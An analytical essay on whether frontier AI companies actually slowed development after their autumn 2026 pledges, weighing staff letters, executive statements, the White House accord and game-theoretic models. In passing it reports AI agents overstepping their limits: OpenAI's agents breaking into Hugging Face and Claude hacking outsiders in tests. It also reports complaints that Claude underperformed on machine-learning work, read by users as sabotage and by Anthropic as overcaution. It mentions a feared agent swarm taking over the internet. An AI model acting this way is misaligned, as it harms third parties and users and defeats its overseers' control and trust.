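OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us". Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. The fear these two dozen expressed about profits is also a prediction about what executives will do.

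One option under debate was for companies to keep their best models internal. A company that did so would give up sales, which a purely commercial developer would hate to do. But it could still use the models to build better ones, and its rivals would find it harder to tell how far ahead it was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that difficulty works against mutual pacing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

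### The employees' open letter

The largest collection of staff opinion is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down or any government to require it.

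A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatures were anonymous. Willison put the total at 1,324 by August 2. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, with xAI conspicuously missing.

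Anthropic's share may be higher partly because the company attracts people who worry about AI. The estimates don't show that 90 percent of its staff disagreed. Many had only a few hours to sign, and the staff numbers included people in sales and other jobs far from research.

Company leaders signed the letter too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. An executive's signature is weak evidence of wanting restraint, because the letter required nothing of the companies and left the next step to the government. A developer in deadlock could have signed just as easily. Coxon, who also signed, resigned within six weeks, while Amodei went on running the company.

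The letter is much better evidence of what researchers believe about the danger than it is about the race. Hundreds of them signed a warning about their own work. But most signers, though they know their own company's models well, have no inside knowledge of whether Google or a Chinese company would respond if theirs slowed down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it was unilaterally slowing the development of GPT-6 Astra.

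Staff can change a company's decisions when they are prepared to leave over them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, and he was back within days. They wanted him back, and many also had money at stake in a share sale. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no such threat. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would also like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

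## The 2026 pledges to slow down as a test

Frontier developers had long said they couldn't slow down because their rivals wouldn't. Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace. If rivals had been the main obstacle, these endorsements should have made it easier for each company to slow down, and some should have done so by early December.

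This is an imperfect changed-premise test. The companies changed what they said that day, but not necessarily what they would do. New evidence of danger had also appeared over the summer, and congressional elections were seven weeks away. A company that slowed down in the autumn might have been responding to any of these, though the order of events helps to separate them.

### From the break-in to the White House accord

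In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a way to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Neither company committed to slowing down in these statements.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. OpenAI stopped part of its training. The Rundown AI (2026) reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold on August 26.

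Anthropic had incidents of its own, in tests it ran without Claude's normal safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had also moved researchers who normally train new models to work on safeguards, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

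Both leading developers had slowed some of their work before their rivals promised anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

On September 6, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his essay *An Alien Mind*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents as they act. He then warns against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". He thought his own field was at risk of turning a sincere reason for racing into a rationalization.

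OpenAI published a second post that day, reporting that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organization. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this figure as evidence against an OpenAI slowdown. It could equally be the reason Pachocki wanted one. He did not specify which companies would have to slow down, what would trigger the slowdown or who would verify it.

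Amodei answered some of those questions on September 12. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pacing doesn't mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm it. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't plot or deceive in any coherent way, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He proposed three steps:

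1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
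3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official and a prominent voice in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

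On September 29, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump at the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These measures could help outsiders trust a slowdown, but none of them limits how fast the companies develop AI. At the same event, Trump backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

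### What the companies had done by early December

| Company | What it said | What it planned | What it had done since September 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry must slow down, and the law should make it | Start training its next model in January; wait 14 days before using new models for AI research | Begun work with embedded evaluators; put off a training run due in November; started moving over 100 staff to safety |
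| OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei; published principles on November 30 | Not sell shares to the public in 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; paused training of its most advanced models |
| Google DeepMind | The direction is correct | Audits and oversight under the accord | No announced slowdown |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | Audits and oversight under the accord | No announced slowdown |

Anthropic did more that outsiders can see than any other developer. By the end of November, embedded evaluators had started work there. Their presence makes it harder for the company to break its pledge secretly, though it doesn't slow development. A developer that planned to pledge restraint and then race would be taking a real risk by letting outsiders watch its training. The size of that risk depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

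On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause in releases would cost Anthropic more, because it would lose sales immediately, but Amodei's passage about the six weeks concerns training.

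Anthropic had already told investors about delaying a training run to guard against theft. This is probably the same delay, so it shouldn't count twice.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next company is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the lead. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time and chips on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, somebody inside would expose it. Outsiders can't easily answer the first reader's question, because Anthropic had never published a November start date. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra was hard to verify for the same reason.

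The delay also looks smaller given how fast the company was moving. Early in November an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, even if the company lost six full weeks of progress, it would do in the other 46 weeks of the year what had previously taken 92. This suggests the pledge had slowed Anthropic only a little so far, which is consistent with Amodei's warning in September that progress would still seem fast.

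The 14-day wait more directly addresses Amodei's fear of AI that speeds up its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the period could grow. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for a law binding everyone. If a developer produced a new model every 90 days, a two-week wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 16 percent, and less in practice, since researchers could keep using the previous model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 67 to 100 percent.

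The difference between the two figures is useful evidence of how much Amodei thinks competition shortens the wait. If he is sincere, he believes the right wait is at least 60 days and that rivals leave him room for 14, so competition cuts the wait by at least three quarters. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way. However, asking for a longer wait doesn't bind a developer until a law passes, and a developer that expected Congress to do nothing could safely ask for 90 days.

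Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 Anthropic employees were moving to safety work. Judging from the share of staff who had signed the employees' letter, the company probably had a little over 5,000 employees that summer, so about 2 percent of them were moving. The moves would matter more if most of these employees had been building new models, because fewer people would then be working on the race as well as more on safety.

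Putting off its sale of shares to the public looked like OpenAI's most expensive decision. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private. He told Fortune this on Friday, September 11, the day before Amodei's essay came out. He may have known what was coming, since both men were involved in the July letter, but OpenAI had evidently decided before any rival publicly promised to slow down. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons not to disclose its finances to investors, since its agents had just attacked another firm. Anthropic did go public, raising $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

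After releasing two smaller models in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced ones, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety tests. Both were acts of restraint, but OpenAI attributed the second to the model's behaviour and would presumably have had the same problem if Amodei had never written his essay. The principles OpenAI published on November 30 count as statements, not conduct, until it acts on them.

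Google DeepMind and xAI appear to have done much less. Both signed the accord, but neither seems to have announced a postponed training run, a waiting period or a transfer of staff. Google says little about its training schedule, so it could have slowed down quietly. But a quiet slowdown would not reassure its rivals, and reassuring rivals is most of what a company gains from joining a public agreement.

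No developer stopped releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic also left its $895 billion in spending commitments in place, but Amodei had not promised fewer releases or fewer chips. In September, Cheng (2026) had warned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

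In October Nathan Calvin of Encode asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed nine things it had done that seemed at odds with its call for a slowdown. Amodei replied at length on X. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange:

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up research | Ordinary business that began before the call for pacing |
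| The new scaling policy without the promise to pause; a separate compliance document with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress playing down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the leaked draft bill | Could have been handled better, and he took responsibility |

Amodei offered his own list of acts from the past year that helped safety and cost the company money or political favour:

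- its work on SB 53 and other state laws
- strict filters against biological weapons
- the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview
- his essay on AI policy
- the clash with the Department of War over military use
- its support for chip controls
- its refusal to sell to Chinese companies
- its long public reports on risk
- the gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund

Anthropic gave up much more for some of these actions than for others. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies and running biological filters cost it real money, and the clash with the Department of War lost it a powerful customer's goodwill. An essay or a risk report takes mostly staff time, and chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

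Amodei is right that the chip team and the computing deals can't count against a pledge he made in September 2026, because they came before it. But so did the items on his own list, so SB 53, the Mythos restriction, the military dispute and the ban on Chinese customers can't count in its favour. They are evidence about Anthropic's character, which Calvin had asked about, but they don't help show whether the company changed course when its rivals said they would.

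At least two of Calvin's complaints concern conduct after the pledge: the remark about second place, which followed the White House accord, and the draft bill. Amodei conceded both. According to the remark, a company has to be winning before it can make anything safer. A company that believed this could never let a rival pass it, however dangerous the race became. In November, Amodei took a softer position in a footnote, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

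He also conceded the point about the letter to Congress. Anthropic had blamed the incidents on a badly configured test rather than on the model's aims, and later backed away from that explanation. It was the kind of excuse that Amodei, its chief executive, had argued against in September, when he warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure and that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

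Calvin conceded less, but he acknowledged in his list that Anthropic had retracted the letter and that its draft bill contained some good provisions. The bill set no limit on pace. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Anthony Cimino explained this by saying the ideas in the September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Six weeks later Amodei published an outline for a law that included speed limits and a power to block the training of models whose safeguards had fallen behind. Cimino's explanation was therefore probably true, though Anthropic could have told Congress in October that the bill left out what the company now thought most urgent.

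Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a higher standard than either man. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you could build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". By that measure, the evaluators and the proposals for a law are the most important things Anthropic did that autumn, because they would make it easier for everyone to slow down. A six-week delay does not change the circumstances. Soares also thinks the company's public statements fall short. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everybody, Amodei changed the subject, according to Soares, and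 later said the chance of things going wrong was not that high.

### How far the lead over China stretches

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out China. Berkowitz observed that nobody there was having the same moment of doubt, and Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because if they slow down more, Chinese projects that aren't pacing themselves will pull ahead.

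In November, Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by every American company would use up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead. But in September he had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By his figures, American companies couldn't delay that long without losing their lead, unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

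Dario Amodei's third step combines talks with China and tighter export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei now backs three bills on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

This arithmetic assumes that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. It may shorten it by less, because Chinese developers have learned partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers American models give. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder, that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind, and that this is why American companies feel safe enough to talk about pacing. If he is right, the companies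 did respond to a change in the race, which was that their Chinese rivals got weaker. Nobody at the companies seems to have given this as a reason.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had already responded to Anthropic's June proposal. It noted that the pause was conditional on well-funded laboratories in several countries stopping together under effective verification, which would require both the United States and China to take part. The commentary also described the proposal as part of a long-term strategy in which Anthropic combined defence work, a position in cybersecurity and policy advocacy to build a narrative about AI safety. Sacks, on the American side, made the same charge of strategic persuasion three months later.

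The Chinese reading has some merit. Amodei asks China to join in slowing down while he lobbies for export controls to keep it from buying the chips it would need to catch up. An American might see the controls as insurance in case talks fail, but an official in Beijing could reasonably see them as a plan to lock in the US lead. In an assurance game, each side has to believe that the other prefers mutual restraint to winning, and the controls make that harder to believe. The governments have at least started to talk. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a panic but wouldn't slow AI development.

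### Elections, advantage or alarm

Sacks's accusation can be partly checked against the timing of the election. The four leaders spoke up 51 days before the vote on November 3. At the time, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If that was the companies' motive, they should have lost interest in slowing down after the election.

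Anthropic announced its delay, its waiting period and its legislative outline four weeks after the vote, which counts against their being purely an election stunt. The timing is weaker evidence against a wider fear of regulation as the motive, because candidates backed by AI safety groups had done well and the new Congress was due to sit in January, just as Anthropic's training run would start. Another of StanislavKrym's readers found that coincidence suspicious. But fear of regulation explains the timing and the number of endorsements better than it explains what Anthropic asked for, since a company that only wanted to soften the coming rules is unlikely to have requested a power that could block its own models.

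Some of the political pressure pushed against caution. In early October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an alarmist approach to AI ahead of Anthropic's stock offering and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. The essay thus lost Anthropic some goodwill in the party that held the White House.

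A leader might also call for a slowdown to protect its lead, since whoever is ahead stays ahead if everybody slows to the same speed. Anthropic's own product gives this suspicion some support. In November, developers complained that Claude seemed to sabotage their machine-learning work. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported the reply from Anthropic's spokesman. He said the company did not degrade answers when users asked for such help, but had limited some AI research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2, including work on kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run fast on chips. Like the earlier limits on Fable 5, these would suit a worried company and one guarding its lead equally well.

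The weakness of this explanation is that companies behind the leader also agreed. Musk had nothing to gain from freezing a ranking in which xAI was well behind. He would gain if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down and xAI didn't, and his post is compatible with that hope, since he gave up nothing by agreeing. A leader guarding its position also wouldn't start its next model six weeks late unless it was sure no rival could use the time.

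The remaining explanation is alarm at new evidence, which is the reason Amodei gave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

The pattern across companies suggests that developers slowed down much more because of what they had seen their own models do than because of what their rivals said. All four heard their rivals promise to slow down on the same day, so all four should have slowed down if those promises had been decisive. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have done so. They are the two whose agents had publicly got out of hand, and both had begun slowing down before September 12. Google DeepMind and xAI had no comparable public scandal and announced no similar slowdown. The comparison is rough, because it covers only four companies and Google and xAI differ from OpenAI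 and Anthropic in many other ways. Anthropic's six-week delay also fits imperfectly, since Amodei said no incident had caused it.

These slowdowns weaken the claim that rivals made slowing down impossible. OpenAI held back training in August and Anthropic reassigned its engineers by September 1, when neither had any assurance from the other. Both slowdowns were short, so the companies can still say that rivals rule out a long one. But once they were frightened enough, both slowed down more than they had said they could.

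### Which game the autumn fits

A developer in deadlock would have welcomed the September agreement publicly, sacrificed nothing significant, and resisted binding rules. Anthropic does not fit this description well. It let in evaluators, delayed a training run in a close race, and asked for a law that would restrict it far more than its own measures had. A leader in deadlock might do one of these for show, but would have little reason to do all three. xAI and Google DeepMind could be in deadlock, or they could be waiting for another developer to go first. Their conduct through the autumn is consistent with both. OpenAI is harder to place. It made real concessions, but mostly in response to failures it would have had to address anyway.

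In an assurance game, the September promises should have mattered a great deal. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer with one rival holds back if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. With three rivals that decide independently, each has to be about 79 percent likely to hold back. If there is also a 30 percent chance that a Chinese project will spoil the agreement, each American rival has to be about 89 percent likely. A friendly post on X can't justify that much confidence, so the failure to slow down together doesn't show that these companies would refuse to if they trusted each other. Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, is the right remedy for this game because it would let each company see what the others were doing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported within days that putting the agreement into practice would be harder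 than reaching it, and only Anthropic is known to have let such evaluators in by December.

The prisoner's dilemma explains more of what happened. The developers kept releasing models and buying chips, and Anthropic waited 14 days by itself while asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 or more. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a slowdown and still be unwilling to start one alone. Sacks overlooked this in his dare when he assumed that a sincere company would slow down without the government and an insincere one wouldn't. Only a binding rule would fairly test the sincerity of a company in that position.

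In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a developer should not slow down alone, but Anthropic and OpenAI both did, a little. The model by Fudenberg and Koh may explain this better than any fixed table of payoffs. In it, firms race at low risk, pace themselves at high risk, and can do either in between. The summer of 2026 may have moved the two companies from low risk into that middle range. They would then be unsure which game they were in, which would roughly account for their small delays, a lot of public signalling and the lack of an agreement.

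Good behaviour now may also be weak evidence of good behaviour later. Afterimage, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would throw away trust for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. A company gives up little by being honest about six weeks while superintelligence is still some way off. It will be more tempted to cheat when it thinks six weeks would decide the outcome, and by then its rivals may be relying on the trust it built up in 2026.

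Anthropic delayed its training run until it could meet a higher standard of security and alignment, and it plans to begin in January. If the evaluators report that Anthropic isn't ready and it waits longer while OpenAI and Google continue, that will be much stronger evidence than the first six weeks. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will want to know whether it met the standard.
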